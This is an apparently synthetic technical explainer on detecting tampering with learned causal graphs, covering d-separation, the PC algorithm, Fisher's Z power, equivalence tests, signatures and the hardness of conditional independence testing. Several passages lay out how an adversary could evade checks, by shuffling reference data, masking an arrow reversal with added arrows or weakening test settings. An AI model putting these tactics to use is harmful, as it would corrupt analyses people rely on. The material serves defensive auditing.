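# Detecting tampering with learned causal models: validation checks and their limits

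## Causal graphs, how they are learned and where they can be altered

A causal graph is a diagram of which variables cause which. An arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects, and no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. Scientists sometimes draw such a graph from what they already know about a subject. They can also run an algorithm that infers one from data, and the result is called a learned causal model. People use it to predict what an action will do, such as whether a drug will help a patient or how silencing a gene will affect a cell. Someone who would profit from a wrong prediction can either edit the stored graph or corrupt the data the algorithm learns from. Checks exist for both kinds of tampering, and most are statistical. How much they catch depends on a few facts about causal graphs and the tests that connect graphs to data.

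### Arrows and the effects of actions

Khamseh (2025), in *Methods for Causal Inference*, a lecture course, uses the example of smoking, yellow teeth and lung cancer. Smoking causes the other two:

yellow teeth ← smoking → lung cancer

People with yellow teeth get lung cancer more often than others, so a doctor could use tooth colour to predict cancer, but bleaching the teeth would not reduce the risk. A causal graph represents this through the direction of its arrows. In *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, Colombo and Maathuis (2012) state that one variable can be a direct or indirect cause of another only if a path along the arrows leads from the first to the second. In this example, the graph has no such path from tooth colour to cancer.

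Now turn one arrow round:

yellow teeth → smoking → lung cancer

This graph contains a path from teeth to cancer, so anyone who trusts it will expect bleaching to prevent cancer. Suppose all three variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the relations are linear, and smoking has a correlation of 0.6 with tooth colour and 0.5 with cancer risk. If an intervention (setting a variable from outside instead of observing it) shifts tooth colour by one standard deviation, cancer risk changes by 0 under the original graph and by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations under the altered graph. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the two graphs fit the observed records equally well.

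### Reading independences off a graph

Two variables are conditionally independent if, once some other variables are known, knowing one of the two adds no information about the other. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) gives an example from biology. Cells transcribe DNA into RNA and translate RNA into protein, so DNA and protein vary together, but only through RNA. Once the RNA is known, the DNA adds no information about the protein. This is usually written DNA ⊥ protein | RNA.

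The graph DNA → RNA → protein is a chain. The smoking graph is a fork, with arrows pointing outwards from the middle variable, but it implies the same form of independence as the chain. Among people who smoke equally, tooth colour does not help predict cancer.

A collider behaves the other way round. It is a variable with arrows coming in from two others, as in Khamseh's example of a car:

fuel → car starts ← battery

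A car's fuel level and battery charge are independent, but both affect whether it starts. If the car fails to start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely, so knowing the middle variable, the collider, makes the outer two dependent. The collider is unshielded if no arrow joins the outer two, as with fuel and battery.

Larger graphs need a general rule, known as d-separation, which Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) give in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. It covers every path between two variables, whatever the direction of the arrows, given a set Z of known variables. A path is open if every collider on it is in Z or has a downstream effect in Z, and every other variable along it is outside Z. If no path is open, the two variables must be independent given Z. This is an implied independence, meaning that it must hold in the data if the graph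 is right.

In a graph where A causes B and C, B and C both cause D, and D causes E, two paths connect B and C. Conditioning on A blocks the path through A, and the path through D is already blocked because D is a collider, so the graph implies B ⊥ C | A. Conditioning on D as well as A opens the path through D, so the graph no longer implies that B and C are independent. Conditioning on E as well as A has the same effect, because E is downstream of D. The graph also implies that D is independent of A given B and C, and that E is independent of everything upstream given D. A defender can test each of these statements.

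### Equivalent graphs and faithfulness

Different graphs can imply the same independences, in which case they are called equivalent and no independence test can tell them apart. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders. For example, a → b → c, a ← b → c and a ← b ← c are all equivalent, but a → b ← c is not equivalent to any other graph. The first two graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between a and b, so the first uses P(a) and P(b|a) where the second uses P(b) and P(a|b). Since P(a)P(b|a) = P(a,b) = P(b)P(a|b), either pair of probabilities determines the other.

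The altered smoking graph is equivalent to the original because it joins the same pairs of variables and neither graph contains a collider. The reversal therefore left every implied independence unchanged, even though it changed the predicted effect of bleaching from 0 to 0.3.

Even without tampering, an algorithm can recover only a class of equivalent graphs from independences alone. It returns the class as a partly directed graph, with arrows where all members agree and plain lines where they differ. One method for handling this ambiguity is IDA, which Colombo and Maathuis apply to gene data. It computes the effect of an action under each equivalent graph and reports a lower bound on the effect's size. For tooth colour and cancer, the three equivalent graphs give effects of 0, 0.3 and 0, so the bound is 0 and the analysis gives no reason to whiten teeth to prevent cancer.

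Going from data back to a graph takes a further assumption. A graph implies independences, but an independence in the data need not come from the graph. Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Khamseh shows how it can fail with birth control pills (B), pregnancy (P) and thrombosis (T). The pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk:

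P = −αB + noise, T = βP + γB + noise, and therefore T = (γ − αβ)B + noise

If γ happens to equal αβ, the two routes cancel and the data show no relation between the pill and thrombosis, even though the pill affects thrombosis through both routes. A thermostat produces this kind of cancellation by design, because it keeps the indoor temperature steady whatever the weather.

Exact cancellations are rare among all possible distributions, so people often treat faithfulness as a mild assumption. Mazaheri and colleagues are more cautious about it, citing earlier work on linear models with normally distributed noise that found most distributions lie close to an unfaithful one. A finite sample from a faithful distribution can therefore look unfaithful by chance.

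### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, learns a graph from independence tests. Khamseh works through an example with four variables whose true graph is A → C ← B and C → D. For instance, A could be fuel, B the battery, C whether the car starts, and D whether the driver gets to work on time.

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables. With four variables that makes six lines.
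2. Test each pair with no other variable known. Fuel and battery turn out independent, so delete the line A–B and record that the empty set separates them.
3. Test each pair that still has a line, given one of its current neighbours, then given two, and so on until no variable has enough neighbours left. Given C, D is independent of both A and B. Delete A–D and B–D, and record {C} as the separating set for each. The lines A–C, B–C and C–D remain.
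4. Look at every unshielded triple, that is, two variables with a common neighbour and no line between them. If the common neighbour is missing from their recorded separating set, it must be a collider. C is missing from the set for A and B, so draw A → C ← B. C does belong to the sets for A and D and for B and D, so it is not a collider there.
5. Give a direction to any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a new unshielded collider or a cycle. An arrow D → C would make C a collider between A and D, which step 4 ruled out. The line becomes C → D.

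Here the algorithm recovers every arrow. If the true graph had been a chain, the algorithm would have found no collider in step 4 and left all the lines undirected.

Step 3 considers only neighbours, which makes the method practical. If no arrow joins two variables, the direct causes of one of them are enough to separate the pair, and those causes are always among its current neighbours. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) reports that the algorithm can handle thousands of variables, provided the graph has few arrows per variable. Colombo and Maathuis cite a guarantee that if the distribution is faithful to the graph and the algorithm has perfect information about all independences, its output is exactly the class of graphs equivalent to the true one. The guarantee also assumes that there is no hidden common cause, meaning an unmeasured variable that influences two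 measured ones. If the records omit smoking, for example, the algorithm will join yellow teeth directly to lung cancer.

With real data, the algorithm has to rely on statistical tests, and their mistakes spread. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC repeatedly on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, changing only the order of the variables. Each run kept roughly 5,000 lines. Over 25 random orders, about 1,500 lines appeared every time, another 1,500 in at least half of the runs, and some 2,000 in half or fewer. Their modified version, PC-stable, removes the effect of variable order on which lines are kept by updating the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round. A defender who relearns a graph and gets a different one therefore can't conclude from the difference alone that someone tampered with it.

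Other methods search for the graph with the best score. *Causal Structure Learning by Using Intersection of Markov Blankets* (2023) describes greedy equivalence search (GES) as optimising the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises every parameter. GES starts from an empty graph, adds arrows and then removes some. It cannot score every graph, because n variables allow at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) of them by Khamseh's count, or some 35 trillion for ten variables. An auditor can trace each missing line in a PC graph to one test with one separating set and repeat that test, whereas a score-based method keeps an arrow because it improved the total score. A graph learned by score still implies independences that a defender can test.

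### False alarms and power

An independence test starts from the hypothesis that the independence holds, and rejects it if the sample departs too far from what the hypothesis predicts. At the 5% level, the test rejects a true independence in 5% of samples, and each such rejection is a false alarm. Power is the probability that the test detects a real dependence. The analyst chooses the false alarm rate but seldom knows the power, which depends on the strength of the dependence, the number of records and the number of variables in the conditioning set.

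For normally distributed data the standard choice is Fisher's Z test. It estimates the partial correlation r of two variables, which is their correlation after subtracting what the conditioning variables explain, and computes

√(n − k − 3) × |arctanh(r)|

for n records and k conditioning variables. At the 5% level it reports a dependence if the result exceeds 1.96. Take a true partial correlation of 0.1 and one conditioning variable. With 200 records the test has a power of about 29%, so it misses the dependence more often than not; with 1,000 records the power is about 89%. Larger conditioning sets cost power too. With 50 records and a partial correlation of 0.3, going from one conditioning variable to twenty lowers it from about 56% to 36%. Categories are worse in this respect, because the test has to split the records into one group for each combination of values, and ten yes-or-no variables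 already make 1,024 groups.

During learning, a false alarm leaves an extra line in the graph. A missed dependence does more harm, as Averin and colleagues stress, because it deletes a true line and can corrupt the separating sets used in step 4, which leads to wrong arrows elsewhere. When a defender tests a finished graph, a false alarm makes a sound graph look suspect, and a missed dependence lets an altered one pass. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence if the sample is small.

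The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If a sound graph implies twenty independences and the defender tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests err independently. This figure is only a guide, because the tests share variables and records and so their errors are usually dependent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but also lowers the power of each test.

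### From records to a validated graph

Several people work on a causal model before it makes its first prediction. Someone collects the records, fills in or drops missing values and converts the columns to common units. Experts add prior knowledge by specifying arrows that the algorithm must include or leave out. The algorithm runs with certain settings, and someone stores the resulting graph. A careful organisation revalidates the graph before using it, which means testing its implied independences again, preferably on reference data, which the defender trusts and the adversary could not alter.

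An adversary can interfere at each of these points.

| Point of attack | What the adversary alters | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Adds, changes or withholds cases | The algorithm learns relations that the world does not contain |
| Missing values | Blanks out chosen entries, or changes the rule for filling gaps | The cases that remain are no longer typical |
| Units | Rescales a column | Correlations stay the same, but a method sensitive to scale can return another graph |
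| Prior constraints | Requires a false arrow or forbids a true one | The algorithm obeys, whatever the data show |
| Stored graph | Adds, deletes or reverses an arrow | Predictions go wrong although data and learning were sound |
| Reference data | Makes them agree with the altered graph | Revalidation compares one forgery with another |
| Test settings | Changes the level, the type of test, the largest conditioning set or the list of independences to test | Lines appear or vanish in learning; an altered graph passes revalidation |

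Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the algorithm learns a model the adversary chose, or merely a wrong one. It takes some skill, because the adversary has to change the test results without making the records look odd. Tampering with prior constraints takes much less skill. All six software libraries that Averin and colleagues compared accept prior knowledge in their versions of PC, and one line in a configuration file can force an arrow into the graph that no amount of untampered data will remove.

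The test settings are probably the easiest item in the table to overlook, because changing them requires no edit to the data or the graph. For the dependence described above, with a partial correlation of 0.1, 1,000 records and one conditioning variable, a defender testing at the 5% level has an 89% chance of detecting it. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 45%, even though the change looks more rigorous. Averin and colleagues recommend routinely reporting the test, its level, the largest conditioning set and the important separating sets. Their aim is reproducibility, but a defender can also compare the current settings with the reported ones.

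### What a digital signature proves

Digital signatures can protect some of these points without any statistics. *Digital Signatures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a digital signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party. If an organisation signs the graph as soon as the algorithm has produced it, a later change to any arrow makes verification fail, including the reversed arrow in the smoking graph, which no independence test can detect. The check needs no sample and very little computation.

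A valid signature does not show that the graph was correct when it was signed. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states, of signed claims in general, that the verifiability of a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". A graph learned from poisoned records or under a false constraint still verifies once signed, and so does anything an adversary signs with a stolen key.

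Signing data earlier reduces the opportunity for undetected tampering but does not eliminate it. If a hospital signs its records on entry, along with the constraints, settings and reference data, nobody can change them unnoticed afterward. However, a false measurement that a clerk enters before signing still gets a valid signature. Signing each record separately also fails to reveal deletions, because the remaining records still verify. A single signature over the whole file does reveal them, but only for records that were in the file when it was signed.

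## Rechecking an altered graph with independence tests

A defender who has a stored graph but no signature to verify can still test the independences the graph implies against reference data, and treat each rejection as a reason to distrust the graph. The reference data can be observational, so the defender doesn't need to run an experiment. Few people run these tests, though. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, notes that health researchers publish many causal graphs but rarely test them against data.

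### An example with four variables

Suppose a drug (X) raises a hormone (M), the hormone raises blood pressure (Y), and salt intake (Z) raises blood pressure as well:

X → M → Y ← Z

M = 0.5X + noise, Y = 0.5M + 0.5Z + noise

X, Z and the two noise terms are mutually independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Raising the dose by one unit raises the hormone by 0.5, and therefore blood pressure by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

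Four variables make six pairs, and arrows join three of them. For each of the other three pairs the graph implies an independence:

- X ⊥ Z (dose and salt intake are unrelated)
- M ⊥ Z (so are the hormone and salt intake)
- X ⊥ Y | M (once the hormone level is known, the dose adds nothing about blood pressure)

The graph also implies four other independences between single pairs of variables, such as X ⊥ Z | M and X ⊥ Y | M, Z. These four follow from the three above, so the defender does not need to test them.

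### Why a short list is enough

The full list of independence statements grows very fast with the number of variables. In each statement, a variable can appear to the left of the ⊥ sign, to its right, behind the bar or not at all, which allows up to 4ⁿ combinations for n variables. Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies*, explain why most of these statements are redundant. If Z is jointly independent of X and M, then it is also independent of X alone and of X given M, so one test of the joint statement covers all three. Rules like this hold in every distribution, and they allow the whole list to be derived from one statement per variable: given its direct causes, the variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it.

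Testing only a set of independences that implies the rest can take far fewer tests. In slides on the same work, Jeong and colleagues (2025) count 76,580 implied independences in one version of a protein network with 11 variables and 16 arrows. Ten of them imply the other 76,570.

The list for the drug example is even simpler, because it needs only one test per unjoined pair and never groups variables. In general, this shortcut requires extra assumptions about the distribution, which normally distributed data satisfy. One is that a variable independent of two others separately is also independent of the two together. This fails, for example, when two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match. The third variable is independent of each coin alone, but the two coins together determine it. With data like these, the defender should test the joint statements.

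Hidden common causes make the list of tests longer. If one of a variable's direct causes is unmeasured, a test cannot condition on it, and the rule of one statement per variable no longer works. Jeong and colleagues give a replacement that needs at most about n × 2ˢ tests for n variables, where s is the size of the largest group of variables linked through hidden common causes. Their algorithm for listing the tests finished within an hour on many graphs of up to 80 variables but timed out on some with 70.

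### Five edits

Suppose an adversary can write to the file that holds the drug graph and makes one change at a time, while the reference data remain sound.

Deleting Z → Y leaves no edge between Z and Y, so the graph now implies a fourth independence, Z ⊥ Y | M. This independence is false because salt still raises blood pressure in the data, and the partial correlation of the two given the hormone is 0.45. With enough records, the test rejects the independence, so the edit can be detected. If the edit had gone unnoticed, anyone relying on the graph would have expected a change in salt intake to have no effect on blood pressure, when the true effect is 0.5 per unit.

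Reversing M → Y gives X → M ← Y ← Z. The same pairs remain unjoined, but M is now a collider and Y no longer is. The altered graph therefore implies X ⊥ Y instead of X ⊥ Y | M, and M ⊥ Z | Y instead of M ⊥ Z. Both new independences are false, since dose and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.2, and the hormone and salt intake have a partial correlation of −0.22 given blood pressure. The defender could catch this edit by testing either one.

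Adding X → Y directly connects X and Y, so the graph no longer implies X ⊥ Y | M. It still implies X ⊥ Z and M ⊥ Z, which are both true, so no test fails. In general, adding arrows to a graph removes implied independences and never creates new ones.

An added arrow also tends to do less damage than a deleted one. If the defender re-estimates the coefficients, the new arrow's coefficient will be close to 0 and the predicted effect of the drug will stay near 0.25. Malinsky proves a more general result for graphs without hidden common causes. Analysts usually estimate an effect by adjusting for other variables, which means comparing cases with the same values of those variables. If a graph contains every true arrow plus some false ones, any set of variables that is valid to adjust for in that graph is also valid in the true one. The extra arrows can make the estimate less precise, but they do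 not bias it. However, someone who reads the arrows directly could still wrongly conclude that the drug would affect blood pressure even if another medicine held the hormone steady.

Reversing X → M is much worse. Like the reversal in the smoking graph, it gives an equivalent graph, X ← M → Y ← Z, so the same three independences still hold. But the predicted effect of the drug on blood pressure falls from 0.25 to 0, because the arrows no longer lead from X to Y. A trial that assigned the dose at random would expose the reversal, because the hormone would respond to the dose.

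For the last edit, suppose the sound graph also contains a hidden common cause U, say the severity of the illness, which influences both the dose X and the hormone M. The adversary deletes U. The list of implied independences stays the same, because an arrow still joins X and M and U has no column in the data, but the predicted effect on blood pressure changes. If U has standard deviation 1 and acts on X and M with coefficients of 0.5, the slope of M on X in the records is 0.7, because it mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of severity. An analyst who doesn't know about U will take 0.7 for the drug's effect on the hormone and predict an effect on blood pressure of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 instead of 0.25.

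Jeong and colleagues point out that graphs with hidden variables can imply constraints on the data besides independences, and a defender could test those too. Those tests don't help here, because the graphs with and without U allow the same distributions of the measured variables. If U had influenced X and Z, which have no arrow between them, deleting U would have added the false independence X ⊥ Z, and the recheck could have caught it.

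### How many records the check needs

The first two edits are visible in principle, but a small sample can still hide them. For Fisher's Z test at the 5% level, the number of records that gives a power of 80% is approximately

n = k + 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(ρ))²

where ρ is the true partial correlation and k the number of conditioning variables. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For small correlations the formula is close to 7.85/ρ², so halving the correlation quadruples the number of records.

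The table gives the formula's result for each edit with the edited arrow's coefficient at 0.5, its original value, and at 0.05.

| Edit | Coefficient of the arrow | False independence | Partial correlation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Z → Y | 0.5 | Z ⊥ Y given M | 0.45 | 38 |
| Delete Z → Y | 0.05 | Z ⊥ Y given M | 0.05 | 3,150 |
| Reverse M → Y | 0.5 | M ⊥ Z given Y | −0.22 | 164 |
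| Reverse M → Y | 0.05 | M ⊥ Z given Y | −0.025 | 12,600 |

These figures are for a single test. With Z → Y deleted, the graph implies four independences, and a Bonferroni correction for four tests raises the requirement from 38 records to about 52, or from 3,150 to about 4,470. The edited graph also implies that Z and Y are independent without conditioning on any other variable, but testing this takes 47 records instead of 38, because variation in the hormone then adds to the noise in blood pressure.

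Deleting an arrow with a large effect can be as hard to detect as deleting a weak one, because the test responds to correlation, and noise in the outcome lowers the correlation. If the effect of salt stays at 0.5 but the standard deviation of the noise in blood pressure rises from 1 to 10, the partial correlation falls to 0.05. The defender again needs about 3,150 records, this time to notice the loss of an effect ten times as large. An adversary who can choose which arrow to delete would therefore benefit from choosing one that leads into a noisy variable.

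### Failures without tampering

A failed test shows a conflict between the graph and the data, and tampering is only one possible reason for it. Jeong and colleagues tested the protein network, which experts had supplied, on 853 records. Three of the ten tests failed at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce 0.5 failures on average. Their slides list p-values of 0.036, 0.002 and less than 0.001 for these three tests, where a p-value is the probability of a departure at least as large as the one observed if the independence held. Two of the tests would therefore have failed even after a Bonferroni correction. Jeong and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the experts' graph may need revision.

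An alarm triggered by every failed test would have gone off for this network before anyone altered the file. Some checks therefore tolerate several failures and measure whether the graph does better than random graphs. Recording which tests fail when the graph is approved also helps, because defenders can look for new failures later.

The adversary can exploit a check that counts failures. Because an added arrow removes independences from the list, it can remove one that was failing. A few false arrows in the right places could give an altered network a better score than the experts' version.

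Once a graph has failed, the defender has to decide whether to keep using it in the meantime. One experiment suggests that it may be better to stop. In *NoisyCausal*, Xu and Fu (2026) had a language model answer causal questions about short scenarios. It answered 81% correctly with their full method, which supplies a causal graph, 65% with no graph, and 61% with a randomly rewired graph. This is weak evidence about other settings, because random rewiring is a cruder change than an adversary would make and a language model may use a graph differently from a statistician.

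### Hiding a reversal behind extra arrows

The recheck catches the reversal of M → Y when the adversary makes no other change. But added arrows remove independences, including the ones that would have given the reversal away. Suppose the adversary first adds X → Y and Z → M and then reverses M → Y. The edited graph has five arrows:

X → M, X → Y, Z → M, Z → Y, Y → M

X and Z are the only pair of variables without an edge between them. The graph implies X ⊥ Z, which is true, so it passes the independence test. But it also implies that changing the hormone has no effect on blood pressure, when the true effect is 0.5.

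At the extreme, the adversary can join every pair of variables. The resulting graph implies no independences, so the recheck has nothing to test and the adversary can put the variables in any causal order. A pass therefore means very little for a graph with few unjoined pairs, and the defender should check how many independences the recheck could test.

### Testing that each arrow carries a dependence

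One remedy is to test the pairs of variables joined by an arrow as well as the pairs without one. If an arrow is real, the two variables it joins should normally be dependent, so an arrow between variables that show no dependence is suspect. In the graph with only X → Y added, dose and blood pressure have a partial correlation of exactly 0 given the hormone and salt intake. A test at the 5% level will therefore find no dependence in 95% of samples, which marks the false arrow as suspect.

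*Testing Directed Acyclic Graph via Structural, Supervised and Generative Adversarial Learning* (2021) states that, when testing a single arrow, the conditioning set must contain the direct causes of the variable the arrow points to and none of that variable's downstream effects. Otherwise the test can find a dependence where there is no arrow. In the drug example, dose and salt intake are unrelated, but conditioning on blood pressure, which both of them affect, gives them a partial correlation of −0.09. With 1,000 records, a test that conditions on blood pressure has about an 80% chance of finding a dependence and appearing to confirm a false arrow X → Z.

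Even a correct version of this test misses the disguised reversal. When each arrow in the five-arrow graph is tested conditional on the graph's other direct causes of the variable at its head, every partial correlation is at least 0.2 in size, so every arrow appears necessary. Other conditioning sets reveal the tampering because they separate pairs that the graph joins. The hormone and salt intake are independent without conditioning, and dose and blood pressure are independent given the hormone. Under faithfulness, no set of variables should separate a joined pair, so a thorough defender would test each joined pair given every set that might separate it.

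Testing both the gaps and the arrows this way checks whether the data come from some graph in the stored graph's equivalence class. *Membership Testing in Markov Equivalence Classes via Independence Query Oracles* (2024) studies how many independence tests this check requires. In the worst case, the number of tests that PC and similar learning algorithms need grows exponentially with the largest number of direct causes of any variable. Checking a given class can take far fewer tests than learning one if some variables have many direct causes but groups of mutually joined variables stay small. Reversing X → M or deleting U leaves the graph in the same class, so the extra tests cannot detect either edit.

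A small sample has the opposite effect when testing arrows, because missing a real dependence makes a sound graph look altered. A real arrow can also fail the test if two causal routes cancel, as when the pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly but lowers it by preventing pregnancy. A failed test is therefore a reason to collect more data before removing the arrow.

### Making the defender show that an association is small

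In an ordinary independence test, the graph gets the benefit of the doubt, and a sample too small to show anything produces a pass. Malinsky proposes turning the test round for use in learning. His version, known as an equivalence test, assumes that the partial correlation is at least some threshold δ in size, and accepts that it is smaller only if the data show this. (The name has nothing to do with equivalent graphs. It comes from clinical trials.)

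For normally distributed data at the 5% level, an implied independence passes if

|arctanh(r)| ≤ arctanh(δ) − 1.645 / √(n − k − 3)

where r is the estimated partial correlation. The last term is a safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows. With δ = 0.1, one conditioning variable and 200 records, the margin is larger than arctanh(δ), so the right-hand side is negative and no result can pass, even an estimate of exactly 0. A pass becomes possible at 273 records. For a true independence to pass 80% of the time, the defender needs about 855.

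The threshold δ is the largest dependence that the defender is willing to let an adversary erase. With δ = 0.1, deleting an arrow with a partial correlation of 0.05 will usually pass the check once the sample is large, because the association really is below the threshold. Lowering δ to 0.03 would close most of this gap, but it raises the number of records required from 855 to about 9,500. Malinsky suggests setting δ from background knowledge, noting that partial correlations below 0.10 may not matter in one application while 0.03 matters in another. He also considers δ = C/√n and finds that values of C between 1.5 and 2 work well in his simulations. That rule suits learning better than security, because the threshold rises as the sample shrinks and an adversary could loosen the check by withholding records.

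Equivalence tests also change the problem of multiple testing. If a graph passes only when every implied independence passes, a graph with even one false independence at or above the threshold passes at most 5% of the time, however many tests there are, so no correction is necessary. But sound graphs are more likely to fail when there are many tests. If each of twenty true independences passes with a probability of 80% and the tests err independently, the whole graph passes only about 1% of the time. Raising each test's pass probability to 99% takes about 1,770 records at δ = 0.1, and the graph then passes about 82% of the time.

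Malinsky's simulations show that passing an ordinary independence test can be weak evidence that a graph is sound. He generated data from densely connected graphs with ten variables, and the usual form of PC missed up to 40% of the true connections, even with large samples and lenient significance levels. In one example with 6,400 records, the true graph had 30 connections. Ordinary PC found 19, and the version with equivalence tests returned 38. At least eight of those 38 were false, but for his purpose of estimating effects, false connections are less harmful than missing ones. A defender who adopts equivalence tests makes a similar trade, rejecting more sound graphs to let fewer altered ones through.

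### Reusing the training data

Fresh reference data are often scarce, but rechecking a graph on the records that produced it gives little evidence that the graph is right. The PC algorithm omits the edge between two variables when a test on those records finds no dependence. Repeating that test on the same records will again find none, even if the graph is wrong.

Suppose the PC algorithm, run on 200 records, misses a real dependence with a partial correlation of 0.1 and deletes the edge between the two variables. Repeating the test on the same 200 records will always repeat the mistake, whereas testing a fresh sample of 1,000 would probably reveal the dependence. Likewise, if an adversary has poisoned the records so that salt intake and blood pressure look unrelated, retesting those records will support the graph learned from them.

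The training data can still expose a later edit to the stored graph. PC kept the edge between Z and Y because every test it ran on that pair found a dependence. If someone then deletes the edge, the same tests contradict the stored graph, so a failure on the training data is informative even though a pass is not.

The defender can split the records, learn the graph from one half and test it on the other, so a chance error in the first half is unlikely to recur in the second. This does not help if an adversary poisoned the file before the split, because both halves then contain poisoned data.

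### Altering the reference data or the settings

An adversary who can write to the reference data can easily hide the deletion of Z → Y by shuffling the salt column, so that each patient gets some other patient's value. Salt intake is then unrelated to everything else, as the edited graph implies, and all four of its independences hold. The column's mean, spread and histogram do not change, so a defender who inspects the columns one at a time will notice nothing. Hiding the reversal of M → Y takes slightly more work, because the adversary has to fit coefficients to the edited graph, simulate new records from it and replace the real ones with them.

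The test settings give an adversary less conspicuous ways to avoid detection. One works if the defender derived the three implied independences when the graph was new and still tests only those. All three remain true after Z → Y is deleted, so the altered graph passes without the adversary changing the data or the list. The false independence appears only if the defender derives the list again from the file under test. The old list is still useful, because comparing it with the new one reveals the deletion of Z → Y, the reversal of M → Y and the addition of X → Y without any data.

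If the adversary can edit the settings, removing one test from the list has the same effect as leaving the list out of date. Limiting the number of records also weakens ordinary tests. With only 20 records, the chance of detecting the deletion of Z → Y drops from 80% to about 49%. An equivalence test is harder to weaken this way because it is less likely to pass with fewer records, so the adversary would have to raise δ instead. The adversary could also switch to a test that cannot detect the kind of dependence in question. The defender should therefore keep the settings and reference data where people who can edit the graph cannot access them.

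### Signing the graph and relearning it

A signature on the graph file exposes all five edits, including the three that the independence tests miss, but it has to cover everything that determines a prediction. Software may store a graph as a grid of zeros and ones with a separate list of variable names, and someone who swaps two names changes the graph without touching the grid. Editing coefficients stored in a separate file would also change predictions without touching the grid. Signing the date and an identifier for the training data along with the graph is also sensible, because otherwise an adversary could restore an older version with a valid signature, perhaps one that the organisation withdrew because it was wrong.

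Relearning the graph can reveal a change that someone made between the learning run and signing, which a signature cannot detect. If the organisation has logged the records, prior constraints and settings, an auditor can run the algorithm again and compare its output with the signed graph. The log should also include the variable order, software version and any random seed. Relearning the yeast network with a different variable order produced different graphs without any tampering, but an identical run should give an identical result, so the auditor can investigate every discrepancy. This check requires one more learning run and storage for the log.

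In the drug example, relearning would expose the deletion of Z → Y, the reversal of M → Y and the addition of X → Y, provided that the original run recovered those parts of the graph correctly. Relearning alone would not expose the other two edits. The algorithm returns a plain line between X and M because the data fit either direction, so an expert must have supplied the arrow. A stored graph with M → X therefore matches the relearned output as well as the original did. The hidden common cause U must also have come from an expert, since PC assumes there are no hidden common causes. The auditor can detect these two edits only if the log records what the experts specified and when.

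Relearning also uses the logged inputs without checking them. If an adversary poisoned the data before logging, the second run will reproduce the poisoned graph exactly, and the auditor will find no discrepancy.

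## What no independence test can guarantee

Fisher's Z test and the sample sizes calculated for it assume normally distributed data, but real data are often not normal. For continuous data, no test can offer a defender both a low chance of rejecting a true independence and at least some chance of detecting a false one, whatever the distribution.

### The hardness theorem

Let X and Y be the two variables under test and Z the conditioning variable. The level α is the highest false-alarm rate the defender will accept. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved the following:

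*Take any number of records and any level α between 0 and 1. If a test rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution in which X ⊥ Y | Z, then it also rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z.*

Here, "continuous" means that the three variables have a joint probability density. At the 5% level, such a test has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given dependence. The defender could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting one graph in twenty at random. The theorem holds for every sample size, even when the variables are restricted to a bounded range, so collecting more records does not help.

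With 1,000 records, Fisher's Z test has an 89% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 in normal data. The theorem therefore implies that the same test raises a false alarm at least about 89% of the time under some conditionally independent distributions.

Milder failures are easy to find. In an example from Shah and Peters, X = Z × N₁ and Y = Z × N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but both spread out more when Z is far from 0, so their extreme values tend to fall in the same records. This makes the sample correlation vary more than Fisher's test assumes, so at the 5% level the test wrongly rejects conditional independence in about 26% of large samples.

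Testing independence is much easier without a conditioning variable. The defender can shuffle the X column many times and recompute its correlation with Y after each shuffle. If X and Y are independent, every order of the column is equally likely, so the real correlation exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones in only 5% of samples. With a conditioning variable Z, shuffling the whole column would also destroy the relation between X and Z. The defender could safely swap X values only between records with the same Z, and if Z is continuous, no two records share a value.

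### Hiding one variable in the digits of another

The proof starts from any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, and builds a conditionally independent one that looks almost the same. Suppose a record has Z = 0.42718639 and X = 0.58. Keep the first six decimals of Z and write the digits of X after them, which gives 0.42718658. The new Z differs from the old one by less than a millionth, but its last two digits reveal X. Once the new Z is known, Y adds no information about X, so the two are conditionally independent. (The formal proof uses binary digits and adds a little noise, so that the new distribution has a density.)

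Moving every number by less than a millionth will rarely change a test's verdict. The test therefore rejects the new distribution about as often as the old one, so its false-alarm rate under the new distribution is about equal to its power against the old one. A test that inspected the seventh and eighth decimals would escape this example, but in the proof the test is fixed first, and the change can then always be hidden in later decimals.

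*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) gives a simpler construction based on stripes. Let Z lie between 0 and 1. If its third decimal is even, X and Y each take a random value in the lower half of their range, and if it is odd, in the upper half. X and Y are independent given the exact Z. An analyst who rounds Z to two decimals finds that X and Y always fall in the same half but can't see why.

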